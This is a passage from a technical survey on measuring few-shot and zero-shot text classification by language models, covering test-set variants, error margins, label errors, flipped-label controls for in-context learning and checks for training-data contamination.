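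On SST-2 without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 91.8%, while the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B scores 95.2% in the other comparison. Differences between the test sets explain most of this gap. Valdes Gonzalez used 47,144 training, 10,102 validation and 10,103 test items, which add up to 67,349, the exact size of the released SST-2 training file. So his test items are largely phrases, many of which have no clear sentiment out of context. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives the example "i will be.", which is labeled "positive" but got the answer "neutral" from the language model.

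The same random split probably helps the trained models, because the file contains overlapping phrases from the same sentence. For example, "still charming" can end up in the training set and "is still charming here" in the test set, and a BERT model trained on the first will usually get the second right. The 872 development sentences allow a fairer comparison of the two kinds of model.

His other test sets are half of the standard IMDb and AG News test sets and a tenth of DBpedia's. Scores on these subsets are less precise than scores on the full sets but measure the same thing.

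Intent datasets also come in different versions. Deußer and colleagues measured 89.5% for Jev on CLINC150 with all 150 intents and an option for requests that fit none. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested the same Jev version on two other variants of CLINC150 from published papers. It scored 92.6% accuracy on one and 86.0 macro-F1 on the other, which has 76 classes. A paper that reports a CLINC150 score should therefore state the number of classes, the number of test items and the measure.

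### Rerunning 24 published papers

Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the classifiers in 24 papers from 2024 to 2026 with zero-shot Jev and kept each paper's test data and measure. On 12 of 46 test sets, Jev scored higher than the paper's method or at most half a point lower. It did so on all eight test sets where the method had not been trained on the paper's labels, but on only four of the other 38. Šuppa and Kopčan had picked 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases, so Jev would probably have done better on a random sample of papers.

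Jev fell short on 34 test sets. On 18 of them, the main cause was an annotation convention that the label name doesn't state. In a hate-speech dataset, for example, the class "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev gave that label to 85 posts, while 150 have it in the dataset.

They tested this explanation by adding sentences that state the conventions, which raised scores by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Rewriting the questions with the help of labelled data raised scores by 14.4 points, so either the sentences described the conventions poorly or the conventions are only part of the problem.

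Šuppa and Kopčan measured what labels add on a scale where the zero-shot score is 0% and the score of the paper's method is 100%. With 500 training labels, rewriting the questions closed a median of 72% of the gap, and fine-tuning an encoder such as RoBERTa closed 59%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, closed 97%. The 500 labels don't include another 376 to 1,000 used for validation.

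This scale is better for judging the effect of the examples than one that starts at the majority baseline, because it excludes what the model already knew. On it, the 2020 few-shot scores of Gao and colleagues close 81% of the gap on TREC, 80% on SST-2, 64% on SNLI and 52% on SST-5. The shares for TREC and SST-2 are nearly equal, but the gap was 65 points on TREC and 11 on SST-2, so a report should give the points as well as the share.

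### The margin of error of one score

A test set is a sample, and another 500 questions of the same kind would have given TREC a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. For accuracy p on n test items,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. The table applies the formula to some usual test sizes.

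| Test set | Items | Accuracy | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank, development set | 56 | 60% | ±12.8 |
| A sample of 100 items | 100 | 90% | ±5.9 |
| RTE, development set | 277 | 80% | ±4.7 |
| TREC | 500 | 90% | ±2.6 |
| SST-5 | 2,210 | 58% | ±2.1 |
| SST-2, development set | 872 | 96% | ±1.3 |
| AG News | 7,600 | 90% | ±0.7 |
| IMDb | 25,000 | 96% | ±0.2 |

A score of 60% on CommitmentBank is compatible with a true accuracy from 47% to 73%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, so testing on only 500 AG News articles to save money widens the margin from 0.7 to 2.6 points.

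Deußer and colleagues used the bootstrap instead of the formula. They randomly resampled the test items 500 times, allowing repeats within each sample, and recomputed the score each time. For Jev on SST-2 the interval runs from 95.1% to 97.5%, almost exactly what the formula gives. The bootstrap is more useful for macro-F1, which has no equally simple formula.

The formula fails when there are few items and the score is close to 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets all nine of TREC's abbreviation questions right, whereas an exact binomial interval runs from 66% to 100%.

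It also assumes that test items are independent. SNLI breaks this assumption because workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, and a model that misreads the caption may get all three wrong. Miller's correction for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. With groups of three, it can multiply the margin by at most √3, so a score of 80% on SNLI has a margin between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

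Valdes Gonzalez ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, and reports 91.35 ± 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AG News. The 0.11 reflects variation between runs on the same 3,800 articles. The margin of error from the choice of articles is larger, at about 0.9 points.

### Comparing two scores

Suppose model A scores 92% on TREC and model B scores 90%. If only the two percentages are available, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The margin of error is then 3.5 points, so the two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

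If both models answered the same 500 questions, the tester can do better by comparing the answers question by question. Questions that both got right or both got wrong drop out. Let b be the number that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. Then

standard error of the difference = √( [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n )

| | Only A right | Only B right | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
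| Models that make similar errors | 14 | 4 | 2.0 points | ±1.7 |
| Models that make different errors | 30 | 20 | 2.0 points | ±2.8 |

A is probably better in the first row, but the second row doesn't show which is better, although neither accuracy changes between the rows. Deußer and colleagues released all the models' answers, so anyone can use this test to check whether Jev's one-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B on SST-2 (about nine sentences) is more than chance. They instead checked whether the two intervals overlap, which is a stricter test and can miss real differences.

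By the same reasoning, if two models disagree on a share d of the items, a test needs about n = 7.84 × d / g² items to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of g. With 10% disagreement, detecting a three-point gain takes about 870 items and a one-point gain about 7,800. SST-2's development set is just large enough to detect a three-point gain, and AG News is nearly large enough to detect a one-point gain. TREC is too small for either.

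*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of test items from noise in a model's answers to the same item. The noise in the answers was larger on most of the coding and mathematics tests in the study. On a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest detectable difference was 11 points with an unpaired comparison and 8 with a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

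Most few-shot classification tests read the label probabilities directly, which removes most of the noise in the answers. Some noise can remain with a commercial service. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed.

Comparisons with a published score are harder, because the individual answers are usually missing. Šuppa and Kopčan resampled Jev's items to test whether its difference from each published score could be chance, correcting for the 46 comparisons. Jev was significantly better on 8 test sets, significantly worse on 30, and undecided on the other 8. They also tested whether the scores differed by less than one point, and could not show this on any test set. So four of Jev's 12 wins were too small to distinguish from chance, and an undecided result doesn't show that two methods are equally good.

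### Variation between draws of examples

These margins don't include the variation that comes from the choice of labelled examples, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that variation. The table shows both kinds of uncertainty for the few-shot scores of Gao and colleagues. The last column gives the margin for the average of their five draws, with a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread.

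| Dataset | Few-shot score | Margin from the test items | Standard deviation between draws | Margin from five draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7% | ±1.7 | 0.9 | ±1.1 |
| SST-5 | 47.4% | ±2.1 | 2.5 | ±3.1 |
| SNLI | 77.2% | ±0.8 | 3.7 | ±4.6 |
| TREC | 84.8% | ±3.1 | 5.1 | ±6.3 |
| RTE | 69.1% | ±5.4 | 3.6 | ±4.5 |

On SNLI, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the draws, so running five draws on 2,000 test pairs each would be a better use of computing time than running one draw on all 9,842. On RTE, the draws and the size of the test set both matter. The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which is about ±7 points for TREC.

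Many published gains are smaller than this margin. Gao and colleagues print their best TREC score, 89.4%, in bold, but standard fine-tuning scored 88.8%, and the standard deviations between draws were 1.7 and 2.1 points respectively. The 0.6-point lead alone doesn't show that the top method is better. Every method used the same five draws, so comparing them draw by draw might show a reliable difference, but papers rarely print the individual scores this requires.

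### Wrong labels and the highest meaningful score

Even a precise score measures only agreement with the dataset's labels, some of which are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten test sets. They trained a classifier, flagged the items where it confidently disagreed with the label, and showed each flagged item to five crowd workers. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported the original label.

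A classifier flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 IMDb test reviews as possible label errors, and crowd workers confirmed 725 of them, or 2.9% of the test set. For 173 of these, most workers agreed on the opposite label. For the other 552, no label had a majority, so "disputed" describes them better than "wrong". The same method gave error rates of 3.9% for a large set of Amazon reviews and 1.1% for a set of newsgroup posts sorted by topic. These are minimum figures, since nobody checked the items that the classifier didn't flag.

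A perfect reader would be marked wrong on all 173 mislabeled IMDb reviews and perhaps half of the 552 disputed ones, and so would score about 98.2%. Jev and Qwen3.8-27B score 96.5%, less than two points below that. A model that moves from 96% to 97% gets 250 more reviews right. This gain is several times the margin of error, so it is statistically significant, but all 250 could be among the 725 reviews with doubtful labels. On SST-2, the same gain is about nine sentences, which is smaller than the margin of error and fewer than the 17 labels that would be wrong at a 2% label error rate.

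In image experiments, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones and did worse on the mislabeled items once people had corrected the labels. The overall rankings on the test sets they examined stayed the same, but some would have changed if a few percent more of the labels had been wrong. On IMDb, a score well above 98% would mean that the model had learned the dataset's labeling mistakes.

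Klie and colleagues distinguish three kinds of problem: wrong labels, where one other answer is clearly right; ambiguous items, where two answers are defensible; and inconsistent labels, where annotators settled similar cases differently. A tester can correct wrong labels. For an ambiguous item, it's fairer to accept either answer or leave the item out. Inconsistent labels need a rule that covers all the similar cases, such as one for how to label TREC questions about where an animal comes from.

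Language models now help find label errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used four models, each with four prompts, to relabel samples from four datasets that test whether one text supports or matches another. Two of the researchers then judged every item where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing either. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, and after correction some models scored up to 15% higher. When the combined models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the original was wrong over two thirds of the time.

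However, this procedure favours the models, because the researchers only reviewed items where the models disagreed with the label. If the models gave the same wrong label as the dataset, it stayed in place and counted as correct. For the combined models, the correction could raise the score but never lower it. Each dataset's sample also had only 160 items, so an error rate of 6% has a margin of error of nearly four points.

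*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found a far higher error rate in FOLIO, an inference dataset that pairs English sentences with logical formulas. About 42.5% of its 275 validation items had errors in the formulas or the inference labels, and correcting them raised the accuracy of strong models by 11 to 23 points. Few of the datasets in the usual few-shot suite are likely to have that many errors. The relabelling by Nie, Zhou and Bansal put the ceiling on MNLI at about 95%, so Qwen3.8-Flash's score of 88.2% leaves room for about seven points of real improvement.

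A tester can estimate the ceiling of any dataset in a few hours. Three people label 200 random test items from the written definitions, without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. The sample includes items that the model got right. If the majority answer matches the dataset's label on 94% of the items, the margin of error is about three points. A score of 96% is within that margin, so the dataset can't measure further improvement in a model that reaches it.

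## Testing whether the model used the examples

Suppose a model scores 80% without demonstrations and 90% with them, and the gain is well outside the margin of error. The demonstrations helped, but the scores don't show how. Demonstrations give a model the label words, the layout of the prompt and a sample of the texts to expect. They also show which label goes with which text. To claim that the model learned from labelled examples, a tester has to show that it used these pairings, usually by changing the labels in the prompt and running the same test items again.

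### Four runs on the same items

The examples are again "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film.", and the review to classify is "No reason to watch it." The last two columns show what a model would answer if it relied only on its semantic prior (the meanings it already associates with the label names) or only on the examples.

| Run | Label on "Subpar acting." | Label on "Beautiful film." | Answer from the semantic prior | Answer from the examples |
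|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Random labels | Either | Either | Negative | Varies with the draw |
| Flipped labels | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Meaningless labels | Foo | Bar | A guess | Foo |

The run with correct labels doesn't distinguish these two models, so the other runs are necessary. Everything except the labels in the prompt should stay the same, including the order of the demonstrations. The test items keep their original labels, except in the run with meaningless labels, where "Foo" counts as correct for a negative review.

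A low score on the flipped run is therefore a sign that the model used the examples. With two classes, a model that follows flipped labels perfectly swaps every answer it would otherwise have given, so its accuracy changes from p to 1 − p, for example from 80% to 20%. A model that ignores the examples stays at 80%.

Scores in between are harder to read. If the model follows the flipped labels on a share f of the items and its prior on the rest, its accuracy is a = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), which gives

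f = (p − a) / (2p − 1)

This is only a rough estimate. A confused model that answers at random scores about 50%, and the formula then gives f = 50%.

A model that follows flipped labels perfectly does not always score one minus its normal accuracy. Answers outside the label set are wrong in both runs, so a model that normally gives 80% right answers, 15% wrong labels and 5% stray answers would score 15% after a perfect flip, not 20%. With three classes, testers usually shift each label to the next one, so a model that follows the shift perfectly gets an item right only if its normal answer was one particular wrong label. If its normal accuracy is 80% and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels, it scores 10%.

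Random labels disturb SST-2 less than TREC, because about half of them are correct by chance with SST-2's two classes, compared with one in six for TREC's six classes. With two classes and four demonstrations, all four random labels are also the same one time in eight. Shuffling the correct labels among the demonstrations avoids this because it keeps the number of examples per class the same. The expected drop in accuracy is often only two or three points, which is usually too small to detect on RTE's 277 pairs.

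A model may associate seemingly meaningless labels with particular classes, such as "0" with negative. Randomly reassigning the labels to the classes for each prompt cancels such preferences on average.

### Random labels that cost almost nothing

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made the random-label run well known with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six models, each with two methods, and counted these as 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the text, and the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable. The models had between 774 million and 175 billion weights, and each prompt had 16 demonstrations in total. The 26 datasets included RTE and CommitmentBank but not SST-2, AG News or TREC.

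Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Labels that were always wrong lowered scores more in some cases. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples.

Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the demonstration texts with random sentences from news articles usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. With the direct method, random English words as labels scored 5 to 16 points lower than random labels from the right set. When Min and colleagues removed the labels or the texts, scores were close to the zero-shot score or below it. So most of the benefit came from seeing the right kind of text, the right label words and the pairing format.

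The score with randomly labelled examples is a better baseline than the zero-shot score, because random labels require no annotation. The difference between that score and the score with correct labels is a fairer measure of what the labelling added.

The result has limits, some of which Min and colleagues point out. Several models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets when used in the direct way, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Some losses were also well above average, such as GPT-J's drop of nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences labelled by sentiment.

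Random labels also leave every class name in the prompt, and accuracy can fall sharply when one is missing. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave all eight demonstrations the same label and tested only items of the other class. In one task, every demonstration had the label "cat" and the test item described a dog. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights scored 12% or less, against 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B classified 42% of the dogs correctly when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

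Liu also used five nonsense words as labels. Across four models, these words together received 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu attributes this to models treating the labels in the prompt as the full list of possible answers. If so, a random draw of TREC questions with no abbreviation question does more harm than a few wrong labels. Liu's tests were small, with at most 100 items per model, but the effects were far too large to be noise.

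### Larger models follow flipped labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped an increasing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class. They tested GPT-3, two later OpenAI families (InstructGPT and Codex), Google's PaLM, and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. They used 100 test items from each of seven datasets, including SST-2, Subj, TREC and RTE, but left TREC out of the flipping experiment because it has six classes.

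The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. By the formula above, the model followed the examples on about 84% of the items. Accuracy barely changed for small models, many of which stayed above 50% even with all labels flipped. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about 50%, while PaLM models fell as low as 31%.

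Wei and colleagues then replaced the label names with "Foo" and "Bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which suggests small models had depended on the names. This run is easier than the flipped one because the model has no old meaning to overcome. A medium-sized model, text-curie-001, learned the new names well enough to score 94% on SST-2, but it did 74 points worse at following flipped labels, where each old name stood for the opposite class.

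The PaLM results suggest that size makes the difference, because those models differ only in size. The OpenAI results are less clear, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, and the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 behaved like a small model. Training after the initial stage evidently matters too, but its effect varies. The model that followed flipped labels best was an InstructGPT model, whereas no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance even with every label flipped. Instruction tuning did help Flan-PaLM when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", with the 8-billion-weight version gaining 9.6 points on average.

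Success with "Foo" and "Bar", like RoBERTa's with "cat" and "dog", may only show that a model can attach new names to classes it could already tell apart. To test this, Wei and colleagues replaced words in the reviews and questions with other words from the same prompt, making the same substitutions throughout each prompt. When they replaced every word, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost all datasets.

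In another task, ordinary language knowledge didn't help. Each example was a list of 16 numbers, and a hidden linear rule decided its class. The largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points and smaller ones by at most 9. None of the models beat a standard statistical classifier on such tasks. Large models can therefore learn a new rule from examples alone, but they are much worse at it than at using new labels for sentiments.

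### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used these controls to measure task recognition and task learning separately. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstration texts and the set of labels but not the pairing between them. For texts x₁ to x_K and labels y₁ to y_K,

P(y | x, pairs) = P(y | x, texts, labels)

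so random labels should do as well as correct ones. Task learning uses the pairs. To measure it, Pan and colleagues replaced the label names with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all wording that described the task.

"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context" tested GPT-3 and two open model families from Meta, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as demonstrations were added. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, such as numbers or letters, small models scored poorly, but scores rose with model size and the number of examples. With 32 demonstrations in total, the largest models did much better with correctly paired abstract labels than with random familiar ones.

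The random-label run probably understates task recognition in large models. A model that learns from the example pairs will also learn from wrong ones, so its score can fall even when it has recognized the task. Pan and colleagues also question the abstract-label measure, because a model may match abstract labels to a concept it already had, which could count as an advanced kind of recognition.

Model size and the number of examples explain most of the apparent conflict between these papers. Min and colleagues worked mainly with models of up to 13 billion parameters and 16 examples, and found only a small gap in performance between correct and random labels. Pan and colleagues found the same in that range, but the gap widened in larger models given more examples. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for a two-class task and included models that were much better at learning from them.

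Two findings about the largest GPT-3 model still conflict. Pan and colleagues found that it did as well with abstract labels on its 16 examples as with correct natural labels. Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks its performance dropped more than that of any other model in its family when "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the natural labels. The two teams used different datasets, prompts and label symbols, and each used 150 or fewer test items per dataset. There is probably no fixed size at which task learning starts, even within one model family.

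### The same model on different datasets

In the "Foo" and "Bar" run, even small models beat chance on SST-2, TREC and Subj with few examples. On RTE, however, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance with eight examples per class, and only the 540-billion-parameter model did well. The two smaller Codex models were also near chance, while the largest scored above 80%. Pan and colleagues also found a difference between task types. As GPT-3 models grew, their scores with abstract labels rose more slowly on inference datasets than on sentiment datasets.

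The likely reason is that more rules fit the examples in some tasks than in others. When positive reviews are labeled "Foo" and negative ones "Bar", sentiment is the obvious difference. Sentence pairs labeled "Foo" and "Bar" could differ in topic, length, shared words or many other ways, and the model has to infer that the labels indicate entailment.

Subj is the odd case in the flipped run because accuracy dropped for every model, including the small ones. Wei and colleagues could not explain the drop. RoBERTa's near-chance zero-shot score on Subj suggests that the labels "subjective" and "objective" may give models little indication of which sentence is which, leaving hardly any prior to overcome.

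Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, looked for task recognition inside the model. They took the model's internal state at a demonstration's label and translated it into words at each layer, the successive stages of processing. They then checked how highly a word that names the task ranked, such as "question" for TREC. Their measure is

peak inverse rank = the largest value, over all layers, of 1 / (rank of the task word)

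so a score of 1 means that the task word came first at some layer. Llama-2-7B scored 1 on SST-2 and close to 0 on TREC. This agrees with RoBERTa's zero-shot scores, which came much closer to full training on SST-2 than on TREC.

The comparison between SST-2 and TREC wasn't quite even. The word "sentiment" didn't stand out on SST-2, so Zhao, Fu and colleagues accepted "positive" as a sign of recognition at a demonstration labelled "negative". On TREC they looked only for "question" at the label "Human", although the equivalent test would have been to look for another class name, such as "Location". They also used only a single one-demonstration prompt per dataset, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

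Their behavioural tests are more useful to someone running a benchmark. The tests put the test text itself among the demonstrations with a wrong label. On TREC and a dataset of emotions in chat messages, models mostly repeated the wrong label, and larger models did so more often. On SST-2 and two simple word tasks, larger models tended to answer from what they had learned in training.

Testing how the model uses its examples matters for methods that retrieve similar demonstrations for each text. On a dataset like TREC, as on Banking77, much of their accuracy may come from copying the label of a retrieved example. Flipping the labels of the retrieved examples would show how much of the score comes from copying.

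### An override rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion weights with correct and inverted labels and concluded that models of this size can't flip their labels. The evidence includes a "semantic override rate", the share of answers in the inverted run that match both the true label and the inverted one. This rate was zero in every condition.

No model could score anything else. Let y be an item's true label and φ(y) its inverted label:

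1. The inversion always changes the label, so φ(y) ≠ y.
2. An answer equal to both y and φ(y) would require φ(y) = y, so no such answer exists.

A model that flipped every answer perfectly and a model that ignored the examples would both have an override rate of zero. The zeros therefore aren't evidence of what the models can do, and getting zero at every model size doesn't show that size makes no difference.

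The table shows accuracies from the same experiment on SST-2, with eight demonstrations in total. The last column gives f, calculated with the formula from the start of this section.

| Model | Correct labels | Inverted labels | Estimated share that followed the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
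| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |

None of the models came close to fully flipping its answers, which would give the base Llama a score of 8.1%. But the base Llama scored well below 50%, so it had partly learned the inverted rule, which the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 had not done with four times as many examples. The instruction-tuned Llama followed the examples less than the base version, in line with the Flan-PaLM results. Size is a poor predictor here, since the 4-billion-weight Gemma followed the examples less than both the smaller and the larger Gemma.

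The prompts may have made it harder for the model to follow the flipped labels. Each one began by asking the model to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG", which the inverted examples then contradicted. A model that kept to the usual meanings was arguably doing what the prompt asked. Wei and colleagues used a bare "Input" and "Output" format with no instruction, which is a cleaner test of whether a model can follow the examples.

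On datasets with more than two classes, the examples seem to have confused the instruction-tuned Llama more than they taught it the shifted labels. On SNLI its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 53.9%, while 23.8% of its answers matched the shifted label and 22.3% were the third label, which was neither correct nor consistent with the examples. If the model had learned the shifted labels, nearly all the new errors would have matched them. Similarly, on AG News 20.8% of answers were the wrong topic that the examples called for and 35.3% were one of the other two wrong topics. Eight examples cover each AG News class only about twice, so this is a hard test.

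Inverted labels can even help. On QQP, a set of question pairs labeled as duplicates or not, the same model scored 40.6% without demonstrations, 71.6% with eight whose labels were inverted, and 78.4% with correct labels. Most of the gain evidently came from something other than the pairing of inputs with labels, presumably the answer format and a better balance between the two labels. A paper that reported only the rise from 40.6% to 78.4% would greatly overstate how well the model learns from examples.

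### More examples or different training

The scores of Krishna Kumar's models were still changing at eight demonstrations. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 86.6% on SST-2 with one inverted example, 76.4% with two, 68.6% with four and 47.4% with eight. Its score might have fallen much further with longer prompts, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that is unable to follow inverted labels from one that needs more examples.

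Many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds of examples in the prompt, can test whether more examples help a model override label meanings. Krishna Kumar cites a 2024 paper on it by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that smaller models struggle to do this even with hundreds of examples. Liu cites the same paper as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases. Both could be true if the effect depends on model size. To check a particular model, a tester can plot flipped accuracy against the number of examples and see whether the curve levels off above 1 − p.

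Another option is to change the model. Symbol tuning fine-tunes a model on prompts from many tasks, with arbitrary symbols in place of the label names. The model can't get the answers from the names, so training rewards it for using the examples. Krishna Kumar recommends this kind of training for tasks whose labels have unusual meanings. Symbol tuning also changes what a benchmark score measures, because the model has had extra practice at the skill being tested. The model's scores are best grouped with those of models trained on other labelled datasets.

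Fine-tuning on a task with flipped labels also works. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. In-context learning alone did very poorly, fine-tuning did much better, and fine-tuning with demonstrations in the prompt did best. Fine-tuning seems to replace a label's meaning more reliably than in-context learning, though 32 reviews weren't always enough for RoBERTa to learn swapped meanings for "great" and "terrible".

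### Two sets of components inside the model

If task recognition and task learning are separate abilities, it should be possible to damage one and leave the other mostly intact. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, did this with attention heads, which carry information from one part of a prompt to another. They scored each head on how strongly its output pointed towards the label words as a group, and on how strongly it favoured the correct label over the wrong ones.

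They then disabled the top 3% of heads on each score, using prompts with eight demonstrations from seven datasets that included SST-2, TREC, SNLI and RTE. The main results are for Llama 3 8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from almost 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Disabling the learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels, so the model had become worse at choosing among them.

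Changing the demonstrations gave matching results. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, leaving nothing to learn from the pairs, disabling the learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, disabling the recognition heads had much less effect.

"Recognition" here means only keeping to the label words in the prompt. Pan and colleagues' definition also includes knowing what the task is and applying what the model learned about it in training. The experiment is good evidence that models use largely separate parts to find the possible answers and to choose among them. It is weaker evidence about whether the choice comes from the examples or from prior knowledge, because both can favour the correct label.

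*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights choose a label. In the prompts, labels such as "foo" and "bar" follow short sentences. Some attention heads write each sentence's class into the position of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, other heads compare its class with the stored ones and copy the label that goes with the matching class.

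To check that the models use the pairing of sentences with labels, Gao and Gao replaced one of six demonstration sentences with a sentence of the opposite class and kept the original label. This cut the odds of the correct label against the wrong one by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length hardly changed the odds. This test is more precise than flipping every label, and anyone with access to label probabilities can run it without looking inside the model.

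The mechanism suggests that the model works out the class of each sentence with abilities it already has, and learns from the examples only which label goes with which class. This would explain why the labels "Foo" and "Bar" are easy on SST-2 and hard on RTE, where small models can't reliably work out the class.

### Reruns on newer models

Gao and Gao also tested flipped labels on one model family with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and found that how much the models follow them varies even within that range. Together with Krishna Kumar's accuracies, this suggests that an ability Wei and colleagues saw only in their largest models now appears, at least in part, in models small enough to run on one graphics card, so the 2023 size thresholds are out of date.

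Larger models still seem to be more sensitive to labels in some settings. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) shuffled the demonstration labels for Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images as well as text. On the paper's simpler tasks, accuracy fell below the zero-shot score, and larger models lost more. This is the opposite of Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations with wrong labels still beat no demonstrations, and is what one would expect from models that learn from whatever pairs they see.

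The text models in the 2026 experiments by Liu and by Gao and Gao have at most 8 billion weights, so the results don't show how a frontier model would behave. Running the controls on a frontier model is inexpensive. All four runs on the 872 SST-2 development sentences take 3,488 requests for one draw of demonstrations, or 17,440 for five.

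## Checking whether the model had seen the data before

A model may have memorized the test texts, even if the labels in the prompt are changed. TREC's questions have been public since 2002 and SST-2's sentences since 2013, long before any current model's training cutoff, so the training data may include test items, possibly with their labels.

### Three kinds of exposure

If a model has already seen a benchmark item, such as the SST-2 sentence "No reason to watch it.", the effect on its score depends on the form in which it saw the item.

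| Kind of exposure | What the training data would contain | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | The review the sentence came from | Usually small, since the page may not give the label |
| Dataset | A copy of the SST-2 file, with the sentence beside its label | The model can repeat the label |
| Instruction tuning | The sentence inside a question about its sentiment, with the answer | The model has practised the task, perhaps on this very item |

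The first kind is almost unavoidable because these datasets consist largely of web text, and it can be harmful. DBpedia's labels, for example, come from Wikipedia's infoboxes, so the original article contains a strong hint about the label.

The third kind is the easiest to document. FLAN, a collection that Google researchers assembled in 2021 to teach models to follow instructions, includes SST-2, AG News, TREC, RTE and MNLI. T0's training mixture includes AG News, DBpedia and TREC but leaves out the inference datasets. Such collections normally draw on the training splits, so the test items can remain unseen. But a model trained on thousands of TREC questions has already learned the six classes before it is given four demonstrations. This training may also be why Flan-PaLM kept to the usual label meanings when its prompts flipped them.

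*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) defines task contamination as the presence of examples of the tested task in a model's training data, whether or not they come from the benchmark. Li and Flanigan searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built on LLaMA. Alpaca's data had eight examples of SST-2's task, and Alpaca scored 14.6% higher than LLaMA on SST-2. Vicuna's had 33 examples of RTE's task, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on RTE. The examples may not explain these gains, because scores moved just as much where the search found none. On CommitmentBank, Alpaca scored 9.8% higher than LLaMA and Vicuna 23.2% lower.

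### Asking a model to finish a test item

Most developers don't release their training data, so an outsider has to look for traces of a dataset in the model's output. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, do this in four steps:

1. Draw ten items at random from one split of the dataset.
2. Cut each item in two. For an inference pair, the first part is the premise.
3. Give the model the first part, the label, and the names of the dataset and split, and ask it to finish the item exactly as the dataset has it.
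4. Count the split as exposed if at least one ending matches the original exactly or at least two nearly match.

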